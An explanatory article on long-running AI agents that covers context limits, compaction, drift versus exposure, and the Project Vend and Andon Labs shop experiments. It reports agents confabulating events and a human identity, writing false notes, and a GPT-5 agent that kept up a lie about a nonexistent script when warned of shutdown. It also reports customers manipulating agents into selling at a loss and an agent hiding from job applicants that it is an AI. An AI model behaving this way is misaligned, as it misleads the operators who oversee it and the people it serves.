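# Long-running AI agent deployments that behaved unexpectedly over time

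## What is a long-running agent, and why might its behaviour change with time?

A long-running AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, that keeps acting for hours, days or months instead of answering a single question. Since 2025, companies and researchers have left such agents to run shops, maintain software, manage inboxes and carry out research. Some have behaved in ways their operators neither intended nor foresaw. Two often-cited episodes are Project Vend, in which an Anthropic model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, and the deletion of a live database by a coding agent from the software company Replit. In both, the trouble came some way into the work, so running time itself might have caused it, but judging that requires knowing what changes in an agent as it runs.

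### From a model to an agent that runs for weeks

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the instructions, tools, memory and schedule that make it an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single request can take hundreds of tool calls. The sequence of observations, reasoning and actions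 is called the agent's trajectory.

Codex stores nothing on the server between these calls, so step 3 can affect step 300 only through text that the scaffold sends again or through something the agent has changed in the world, such as a file. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. If an agent behaves differently on Friday than it did on Monday, and nobody has swapped the model or rewritten its instructions, the cause is the accumulated text, changes in its surroundings, or chance, since a model's outputs are partly random.

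The text accumulates quickly, but a model can take only a limited amount into account at one time. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens (roughly, fragments of words). Quality suffers well before the text reaches the limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens grows. This happens in all models, though less severely in some. It happens partly because the model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, or ten billion pairs at 100,000 tokens. Training data also contain more short sequences than long ones. Anthropic describes the loss of precision as gradual, with no sudden collapse in performance.

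When the context window fills up, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary. It keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool outputs, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance emerges only later. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how developers can write their own summarisation prompt for cases in which the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. A one-line prohibition from the first morning might be lost in this way, because the recent work may not refer to it. An operator cannot always check whether it survived. Codex's current method replaces the old text with an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as opaque and not meant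 for people to interpret.

An agent can also work around the context limit by writing notes to files outside the context window and loading them later. The shopkeeper agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had note-taking tools because the shop's full history would have overflowed its window. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs, with a search tool over both. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, explains that OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important information just before a compaction. The agent can edit all of these files, including the ones that hold its operating instructions. This is convenient, but it also means that a false entry comes back in later sessions with the same standing as a true one.

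None of this yet makes an agent run for weeks, because the loop stops whenever the model hands control back to the user, and something has to start it again. OpenClaw did this with a "heartbeat". Every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins), the software sent the agent a message telling it to work through a checklist file and raise anything that needed attention. If nothing did, the agent returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discarded. If nobody had written a checklist, the software still woke the agent, and the model decided what to do. The default message also told the agent not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, so OpenClaw's developers evidently had considered that old tasks might carry over. OpenClaw has since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs (*Heartbeat migration*), but a new installation still comes with a "Proactive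 check" that normally runs every 30 minutes. At that rate, an agent wakes 48 times a day, or 1,440 times in a 30-day month. If it made seven tool calls each time, it would take about 10,000 steps in a month.

### Three durations that are easy to confuse

News reports tend to give one figure for how long an agent "ran". That figure may be the length of the project, the length of unattended operation (when no person reviews the agent's actions as they happen), or, more loosely, the amount of text that had built up in the context window. These can differ enormously for the same agent.

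A long project doesn't necessarily involve much activity or initiative by the agent. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* defines such an agent as one that exists continuously but runs intermittently, and gives the example of an agent that is dormant 99% of the time. At that rate, a 30-day deployment contains about seven hours of activity. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied were switched on around the clock for two weeks, but people initiated most of their actions and supplied most of the high-level direction.

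Unattended stretches are usually short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code works for a median of around 45 seconds between starting and stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user may still be watching during these stretches. Experienced users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions, but they also interrupt it more often than beginners do. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the advertising company Monks describes much longer runs, in which coding agents worked for 36 to 48 hours within projects that can take several days. He adds that they made no mistakes, which is the company's own claim. These run times are often confused with the "time horizon" that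 the evaluation organisation METR publishes for each new model, which measures how long a task would take a person. The model may finish the same task much faster, so a horizon of several hours is little evidence of how long anybody leaves an agent alone.

The amount of text an agent works from doesn't track its age or how long it has run unattended. An OpenClaw heartbeat sends about 100,000 tokens to the model with its full conversation history attached, but 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. An agent that has existed for six months may therefore act on a few pages of text, while a coding agent started this morning may have filled its window and gone through several compactions. The distinction matters because different suspected causes of changed behaviour depend on different measures. Losing an early instruction depends on the amount of text and on compaction. The build-up of uncaught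 errors depends on how long the agent runs unattended, and a tangle of old promises and notes depends on the age of the project.

### Tail contexts

A tail context is a situation that is rare or absent in a model's training and testing but can arise in use. Some tail contexts come from outside the agent, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a server returning an error that nobody has seen before. An agent that runs longer will meet more of these because more happens to it.

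A long run also produces its own rare situations, or tail contexts. Suppose an agent has handled a small firm's inbox for three weeks. It now relies on its own notes, one of which is wrong. It has promised a customer a refund but has not yet sent it. One colleague has learned that it gives in if she asks twice. A tester could have checked any of these ordinary facts, but the combination is peculiar to this agent and partly a result of its own earlier actions. The number of possible combinations also grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step could turn out in only two ways that matter, thirty steps would allow more than a billion different histories.

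Nearly all of those histories will be alike in the respects that affect behaviour, so the sum proves less than it might seem to. A new history is dangerous only when it differs in a way that the model handles badly. Still, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match those of actual use, and says that an evaluation is most useful when its trajectories are about as long as the real ones. Very long contexts may also be tail contexts simply because training data contain fewer of them.

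### Exposure and drift

A longer run can fail more often for two reasons. One is exposure, the effect of taking more steps at the same risk per step. The other is drift, a change in the risk or character of each step caused by what has built up earlier in the run. OpenAI mentions both in general terms. It says that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which is exposure, and it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which is drift. Neither statement includes a failure rate per step, so the figures below are calculated from made-up risks and do not measure any actual agent.

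Let p be the chance that a given step goes seriously wrong, and assume that it is the same at every step and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting through one step is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, the chance that it fails at least once is about 1% over 100 steps and about 63% over 10,000. The total risk grows even though the agent is as reliable at the last step as at the first. An afternoon without incident therefore gives an operator little reason to leave the agent alone for a month.

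If p starts lower, at 1 in 100,000, and stays there, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is about 10%. If p climbs steadily to 1 in 10,000 over the run, the chance is about 42%, so drift adds about 32 percentage points. (For small risks, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−s), where s is the sum of the risks of all the steps. Here the average risk per step is 5.5 in 100,000, so s is 0.55 over 10,000 steps.)

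The total cannot reveal how the risk moved, however. A constant risk of 5.5 in 100,000 also gives 42%. So does a risk that starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls, as it might if operators correct the agent's instructions and its notes improve. What separates these cases is the failure rate per step early and late in the run, among the runs still going:

| Risk per step over 10,000 steps | At least one failure in the whole run | Failure in the first 1,000 steps | Failure in the last 1,000 steps, if none before |
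|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Constant at 5.5 in 100,000 | 42% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Rising from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 42% | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| Falling from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 42% | 9.1% | 1.4% |

One run is not enough to show drift. Suppose an agent works without trouble for 9,000 steps and then does something disastrous. The chance of a first failure in the last tenth of the run is about 6% under the rising risk and about 3% under the constant risk with the same total, so such a failure is less than twice as likely with drift as without it. Even a hundred runs would give only about one early and six late failures under the rising risk, compared with about five and three under the constant risk.

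The runs must also be comparable, which is hard to arrange. If the difficult part of a job comes at the end, or if the operator grants wider permissions in the second week, the rate per step will rise even though nothing has built up inside the agent. The late rate can also be misleadingly low if some runs are riskier than others from the start, because the risky runs fail first and drop out, leaving the safer ones.

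### Three kinds of evidence

Real deployments, in which somebody relies on the agent's work, show that a behaviour occurred under real conditions and what its consequences were. They seldom show how often it occurs, because agents that did nothing remarkable go unreported. Large collections of usage data are also limited. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents for its study of autonomy, but it could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it could not reconstruct how one action led to the next. Its Claude Code data cover whole sessions, but only for one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

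In a staged deployment, researchers set up working agents with real accounts and real tools to study them, often while trying to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers do this for two weeks. They state that they wanted to establish that certain failures exist, which takes only one concrete counterexample, and did not try to estimate rates. The frequency of failures under such pressure is a poor guide to how often an agent fails when nobody is trying to break it. Some deployments are only partly staged. Project Vend, for example, had real customers and real goods but was built as an experiment.

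Simulations put the agent in an artificial environment, such as the simulated vending-machine business in Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs. Researchers can start the same simulation many times from the same point, vary one thing, and count failures early and late, which they need to do to tell drift from exposure. But simulations are less realistic than real deployments, because simulated customers and suppliers do only what the designers provided for, and designers are most likely to leave out the odd circumstances that make up a tail context.

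## What happened when Claude ran a shop for a month?

Andon Labs already had a simulated shop, Vending-Bench, when its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, decided to see how real customers would treat one. They recall in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that they took almost exactly the same code, replaced the simulated parts, and had a first version working in about three days. They feared that people would vandalise a machine in a public place, so they asked Anthropic, already a client, and it gave them space in its San Francisco office. The shop became phase one of Project Vend in spring 2025.

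### The shop and its instructions

The shop was a small fridge with some stackable baskets on top and an iPad on which customers checked out their own purchases. The model that ran it was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic nicknamed "Claudius" to tell it apart from more normal uses of Claude. (Petersson remembers it as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's report, which came out within three months of the events, gives 3.7.)

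Anthropic published part of the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Under these instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt included a name, an email address, a starting balance, the address of a "home office" that doubled as the main storeroom, and a warning against ordering much more than would fit. Each slot in the machine held about 10 products, and storage held about 30 of each product. Claudius was "a digital agent" in the prompt, so "the kind humans at Andon Labs" could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free.

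Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. It could search the web, keep notes on things like balances and projected cash flow, change prices in the checkout system, and email wholesalers and Andon Labs. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who talked to it on Slack, a workplace chat program. Anthropic told it that it could sell more than ordinary office snacks and drinks.

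Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop in person and also played the wholesalers, which nobody told Claudius. Its messages to suppliers and to its restocking contractor therefore went to the same small company. The email tool could not send real emails, and some of what the setup presented as email was really Slack. *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's article for The New Yorker, describes the rerouting of supplier messages as a precaution. The rerouting also meant that Claudius's purchasing was not strictly unattended, since any order it tried to place went through a person.

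### The trading record

Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. When another suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. It kept track of its stock and ordered more when items ran low. Anthropic's employees tried to get it to misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, but it refused orders for sensitive items and would not give instructions for producing harmful substances. According to Lewis-Kraus, one customer's wish list included methamphetamine, and another customer asked about broadswords and flails.

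Claudius was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online in the United States, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

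The shop's steepest loss came from selling metal items. An employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which set off a run of orders for what Claudius later called "specialty metal items". Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, so it sold potentially high-margin goods below cost. Lewis-Kraus reports that the shop's net worth fell by 17% in one day in April, during what he calls an inadvertent fire sale of the cubes.

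Claudius issued numerous discount codes to employees who pressed for them on Slack, and let many others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, which meant an item needed a markup of a third just to break even. When an employee asked whether this was wise, given that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

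Either forgetting or compliance could explain that reversal. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the substantial difficulties of this first version. It also speculates that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant whatever a user asked. Petersson gives the same account of Claude's compliance. He and Backlund had wanted an entrepreneur that might stock an item once five other people had asked for it, but they got an assistant that fetched whatever anybody requested. Claudius's notes from those days would help distinguish the two explanations. If the decision to end discounts was missing from them, Claudius had forgotten it. If the decision was there, Claudius had given more weight to the latest polite request.

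Most of the other mistakes did not take a month to appear. A tester could have offered $100 for a $15 six-pack on the first morning and got the same answer, and Claude could quote a price without checking the cost in a single exchange. Over a longer run, such errors repeat and their cost adds up. The return of the discounts is a little different, because it could only happen some days after Claude decided to stop them.

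Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that the shop had come close to success. It thought that better prompts, easier business tools and a system for tracking customers would fix many of the failures, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", since an AI only has to match human performance at a lower cost in some cases. The strongest objection to drawing commercial conclusions is that the customers were Anthropic's own staff. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote on his blog that they evidently could not be trusted not to trick the machine into running a bad business. Petersson concedes that the people in that building were a very narrow sample, and Anthropic later wrote that "mischievous" employees had goaded Claudius into selling at a substantial loss.

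The objection applies to the free cubes and the discount codes, so the shop's losses are a poor forecast of what an agent would lose among indifferent customers. It does not apply to the Irn-Bru, where the customer offered more than six times the online price, or to the Coke Zero, where the customer gave sound advice. There is also no report of an employee persuading Claudius to make up the Venmo account.

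### From 31 March to 1 April

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The experiment's oddest episode therefore fell near the middle, on days 19 and 20 of 36.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. This was confabulation, a fluent but false description of events, and was no stranger than the Venmo account. But when a real Andon Labs employee pointed out the mistake, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

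Lewis-Kraus describes what appears to be the same exchange in more detail. After several customers complained about orders that had not arrived, Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management to report the "unprofessional language and tone" of the employee whose job was to help it. It said it had also called the company's main office to complain. Backlund tried to calm things down and told Claudius that it seemed to have hallucinated the call, because Andon Labs did not have a main office. Claudius then falsely claimed to have visited the company's headquarters in person.

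Anthropic says that during the overnight exchanges, Claudius claimed to have gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace to sign the original contract with Andon Labs. That is the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. Anthropic says Claudius then seemed to suddenly start acting as a real human.

On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The Decoder describes a Slack message in which Claudius told someone called Connor that it was at the vending machine in that outfit. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or deliver anything in person. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, but its email tool could not send real emails, so the messages presumably never arrived.

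Claudius later noticed that it was April Fool's Day, and The Decoder's wording suggests that somebody mentioned the date. Its notes then included an entry about a meeting with Anthropic security, at which it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, and Anthropic states that no part of the episode was a joke. Claudius gave the puzzled employees the explanation from its notes, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop, about a day after it had first mentioned Sarah.

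### Candidate triggers

Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that it did not understand exactly what had triggered the confusion. In November, when CBS News asked Anthropic's Logan Graham how Claudius could have come to think that it wore a blazer and tie, he said, "we just genuinely don't know." The possible triggers can still be compared by how well they explain why this happened on 31 March and not in the eighteen days before, and why it took the form it did.

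Anthropic raises the false elements in the setup as a possible explanation. It says Claudius had discovered some of them, such as the fact that it was communicating through Slack when its instructions had said email. Some distrust of Andon Labs would therefore have been reasonable, and Claudius did become suspicious of the company before claiming to be human. Claudius also had reason to be unsure whom it was talking to, because Andon Labs was behind both the wholesalers and the restocking. A discovery on 30 or 31 March would explain the timing rather well, but Anthropic does not date it. Noticing a real deception would justify suspicion, but it would not justify inventing a Sarah, a phone call or a suit of clothes. The false elements were presumably also still in place on 2 April, when Claudius was behaving normally.

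The prompt better explains the form the episode took. It cast the model as a business owner with a name, an email address and a home office, and nearly everyone who fits that description in a model's training text is a human who might phone contractors, sign contracts and wear a blazer. But the prompt also called Claudius a digital agent, in the line explaining why it needed Andon Labs' humans for physical work. If the scaffold sent the prompt with every call, as scaffolds commonly do, the model had that line in its context while it was promising to deliver drinks by hand. Both the role and the disclaimer had also been in the prompt since the first day, so the prompt cannot by itself explain a change on the nineteenth.

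The accumulated conversation did change from day to day, but the amount of text probably doesn't explain what happened around 31 March. Length is an obvious possible cause because Backlund says that very full context windows tended to derail the models of that period, which developers had not yet trained for such use. He and Petersson learned this from Vending-Bench. However, the Vending-Bench scaffold used a sliding window, which drops the oldest text as new text arrives and so keeps the total constant. If the shop inherited this with the rest of the code, its window had probably been full well before 31 March and was just as full in the quiet weeks afterwards.

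The content of the text looks like a more promising explanation, because it included Claudius's own earlier statements, and each new claim supported the last. When an employee denied that Sarah existed, Claudius treated the employee as the problem. It backed up its complaint by claiming there had been a phone call, and when Backlund denied the call, it claimed to have signed a contract in person. That implied it had a body, which fitted with its later claims that it could deliver drinks and be recognised by a red tie. If so, an early error would become a settled false belief within hours without further outside influence, and the argument with Andon Labs would speed this up because Claudius had to reply to each denial.

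This account doesn't explain the first step, but that step may need no special cause. Claudius had already made up a Venmo account, and the invented conversation may have been another error of the usual kind, occurring at the usual rate, that happened to come during a dispute over missing orders. In the previous section's terms, exposure would explain why Claudius invented Sarah, and drift would explain how it went from there to claiming to wear a blazer. This explanation fits the published record better than one based on the setup or the prompt, but it is still a reconstruction after the fact from a single run.

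The date may have influenced the episode. A two-day episode could have fallen in 35 places in the 36-day run, and only two of them include 1 April, so the chance of an overlap was about 6% if the date had no effect. Text about 1 April often includes absurd claims made with a straight face, and a model given the date might become more likely to produce similar text without writing down a plan to play a joke. Anthropic's assurance that the episode was not a joke would not rule out this influence.

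One objection is that the trouble began on the afternoon of 31 March. This objection is weaker if the scaffold showed the model Universal Time, because 1 April then began at 5 p.m. in San Francisco, but Sarah would still have had to appear late in the afternoon. The events also don't look much like a prank, since they started with a quarrel about restocking and led to repeated appeals to security. And the 6% figure overstates how surprising the coincidence is, because nobody would have calculated it if the episode had fallen a week earlier. Anyone who holds the logs could test the date's effect fairly easily by restarting the model many times from the text it had at noon on 31 March, changing only the date, and counting how often a Sarah appears. The same method could test the effect of removing the quarrel or the false label on the Slack messages.

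### Why the recovery is also puzzling

Anthropic says it is unclear why the episode began or how Claudius recovered. People had accurately corrected it at least three times, about Sarah, the phone call and the clothes, but each time the behaviour continued or got worse. Claudius's fourth invention, the meeting with security, ended the episode.

That meeting closely resembles the conversation with Sarah. In both cases Claudius reported an exchange with staff that had never happened, and then acted on it. The first report led it away from its role as a digital shopkeeper, and another confabulation led it back on 1 April.

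One possible reason is that the false story was consistent with everything in the context window. To accept the employees' correction, Claudius had to treat a day of its own statements as baseless, with no explanation for why it had made them. The prank story supplied one. In it, Claudius was an AI, which matched the prompt and what the employees had said, and it had claimed to be human because somebody had altered it to do so. The date may also have helped, even if it played no part in starting the episode. April Fool's jokes usually end with somebody revealing the joke and everyone carrying on as before, and the entry in the notes follows that pattern. Anthropic says only that the date seemed to provide Claudius "with a pathway out". The claims might have faded anyway, as the overnight messages dropped out of the window.

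The recovery is also uncomfortable for an operator, because nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs had found and repaired a fault. A supervisor who looked only at the agent's conduct on 2 April would have seen it running the shop normally, even though its notes contained a false account of a security meeting. Claudius's explanation of what had gone wrong was coherent and cited a source, but it was worthless as evidence.

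### How much Anthropic made of it

Anthropic did not conclude from this one case that identity crises would be common among AI agents in a future economy. It did think the episode illustrated how unpredictable these models are in long-context settings. It also thought Claude's sudden suspicion of Andon Labs resembled behaviour its alignment researchers had found earlier, in which models could be too righteous and over-eager in ways that might put legitimate businesses at risk. It added that such behaviour could distress an agent's customers and coworkers. Its larger worry was that if many businesses use agents built on similar models, those agents may go wrong for similar reasons, and the effects could cascade.

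The disclaimer is right, and the phrase about long contexts arguably needs one too. The trigger is unknown, so linking the episode to the length of the run is an assumption. Claudius ran for another sixteen days, with more history and presumably more notes, and Anthropic reports no second episode. That doesn't support the simple idea that an agent becomes less stable the longer it runs. The record fits better with a cause that depends on what is in the context at a given moment, though the episode could also have been bad luck.

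Project Vend was an experiment, and much of its value lay in its failures. Futurism objected that most companies would have scrapped Claudius after such a crisis, whereas Anthropic took it as an opportunity to improve the scaffolding. The objection would be fair if Claudius had been running an ordinary business, since no shop would keep a manager who had directed payments to an account that did not exist and then reported itself to security. Andon Labs gave Claudius more advanced tools, and the two companies went on to a second phase with a newer model.

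## Did better models and tools make AI-run shops reliable?

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept running and modifying the office shop after the first phase. By December 2025, when Anthropic reported on phase two of Project Vend, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, but people still had to step in when the agents got into awkward situations with customers. Andon Labs then gave another agent a street-front shop with human employees, where the mistakes were different.

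### New models, tools and colleagues

Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Nobody trained these models to run a shop, and Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation. Most other changes were to the scaffold. Claudius got a system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item, which would have helped when it was selling tungsten cubes below cost. It could compare suppliers in a web browser, set itself reminders, and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. It still could not buy anything without a person.

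A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive and Claudius's manager, and a third, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. The business, which Claudius named "Vendings and Stuff", added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in Anthropic's New York and London offices.

Newer models alone did not make AI-run shops reliable. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from the middle of this period, covers seven vending machines at AI and AI-adjacent companies, with more than 500 users and six models. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff intervened regularly. The company anonymised the examples, but some plainly come from agents trading as Vendings and Stuff.

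In one of them, an agent running on Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything, including special orders, cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 credits for $1 each. One customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By the agent's count, it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 of revenue. A customer had earlier persuaded it to include scores for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent prioritized those scores over profit. When somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

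Trading improved later, but it's impossible to say exactly why. The model, tools and instructions all changed, and customers had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic acknowledges that it kept changing the setup throughout and that there was no clean break between the phases.

### Why procedures helped more than a manager

Anthropic says that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new instructions made it check both with its research tools first. Prices and waits increased, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic said it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, because checklists give an organisation a kind of memory.

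That explanation fits how these agents work. If the scaffold sends an instruction with every call, the agent doesn't have to remember last month's loss. The instruction also makes the agent look up a cost when it needs the figure. Neither benefit requires the model to have better commercial judgement, and the Happy Hour suggests that it often had very little.

Seymour Cash was supposed to oversee Claudius and supply some judgement. It could set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel. In one message, Cash praised Claudius for taking $408.75, set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, and told it to "Build the empire". Cash listed revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the amount still needed as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

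After Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, so Cash was not responsible for the whole drop. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash.

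Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, which Anthropic thinks is why it shared many of the same blind spots. Suppose Claudius and its manager would each wrongly accept one bad request in ten. If their errors are unrelated, only one bad request in a hundred gets past both, but if they make exactly the same errors, one in ten still gets through, as it would without a manager.

Clothius was more useful than Cash. Many of its products made a decent profit, and it even made money on some tungsten cubes, especially after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Cash, by contrast, mostly gave a second opinion on Claudius's work.

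### Old weaknesses and new ones

The managers at Anthropic sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Cash had been talking all night about "eternal transcendence". In one such exchange, the agents celebrated taking the business from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius listed 27 notes chronicling the journey. Anthropic links this to a tendency it had already called a "spiritual bliss attractor state" in the system card, or safety documentation, for its Claude 4 models. It eventually stopped the overnight talk with more forceful prompts.

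In Andon Labs' multi-agent deployment, customers were asking for refunds that only the company's staff could issue, and the staff did not respond for some time. The chief executive agent began reasoning in capitalised lines about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style. Andon Labs noticed that such language seemed to increase over time as models exchanged messages with themselves or each other, and that it was usually worst when agents talked to each other. In extreme cases, the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Although agents talked of empire, Andon Labs found no case in which one acted on it by trying to seize power.

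This escalation is better evidence of drift than the trading mistakes of the first phase, because Andon Labs describes a change within the run, with each message making the next more intense. It is still only an observation, as Andon Labs does not report how often the escalation happened early in the run and how often late.

A single odd request was enough to cause other failures. An Anthropic product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree to a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling any difference between that and the January price. The agents had researched the price of onions and saw no other issue until another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 United States law, bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan. Such requests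 are rare, and few human shopkeepers would have known about the law, but a careful one might have asked whether a snack shop should trade in futures.

When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius offered to message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of knowing who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it replied that the job would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

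During a vote on what to name the new chief executive agent, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the votes, apparently confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic had to restore Cash as chief executive.

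Claudius was too trusting in all three cases, and another person had to step in each time. Anthropic again attributes much of this to training the models to be helpful. Some models also invented things to please people. Andon Labs describes an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 that claimed to fill Amazon shopping baskets with a script it did not have. When Backlund questioned it, it gave him the script's name and a list of inputs. When he warned that it might be shut down, it promised to stop using the script but did not admit that the script didn't exist. Claudius had defended the imaginary Sarah in a similar way, but this agent ran on a newer model from a different company.

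The most reliable safeguard was having a person place the orders. Some users made a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only users' names, so it had little chance of telling the fake profile from the real one. No one received a laptop at that price because a human still had to place the order.

Anthropic noticed that its employees were trying to fool the shop less often. It wanted hostile users in a place it did not control, so it had reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both the first-phase and second-phase setups in their newsroom. The reporters found what Anthropic calls "creative ways" of getting free goods, and Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that they manipulated the machine quickly. Their success makes it harder to credit the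 calmer trading at Anthropic entirely to an agent that was harder to fool, since trading was calmer partly because customers had grown bored. But the reporters, like Anthropic's own staff, were trying to break the shop.

Petersson has since claimed that the office vending machine runs about as well as humans could run it, according to Fortune (2026). This assessment comes from the machine's own operator, but it is consistent with the improvement Anthropic reported in December.

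### A shop with a lease and employees

For their next test, Petersson and Backlund signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, and told it to turn a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop opened on 10 April 2026 and that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

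Luna's job was much broader than running a fridge. It chose what Andon Market would sell, found painters and contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. It stocked candles, prints, games and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI. The job also gave Luna power over people who had not volunteered to try to trick it. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends solely on an AI's judgement.

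Luna did not always tell applicants in phone interviews that it was an AI, and Backlund told Observer that in some cases it chose not to. Luna told an Andon Labs employee that mentioning it first "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". In one interview, an applicant remarked that the camera was off, and Luna then admitted that it was an AI and had no face, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

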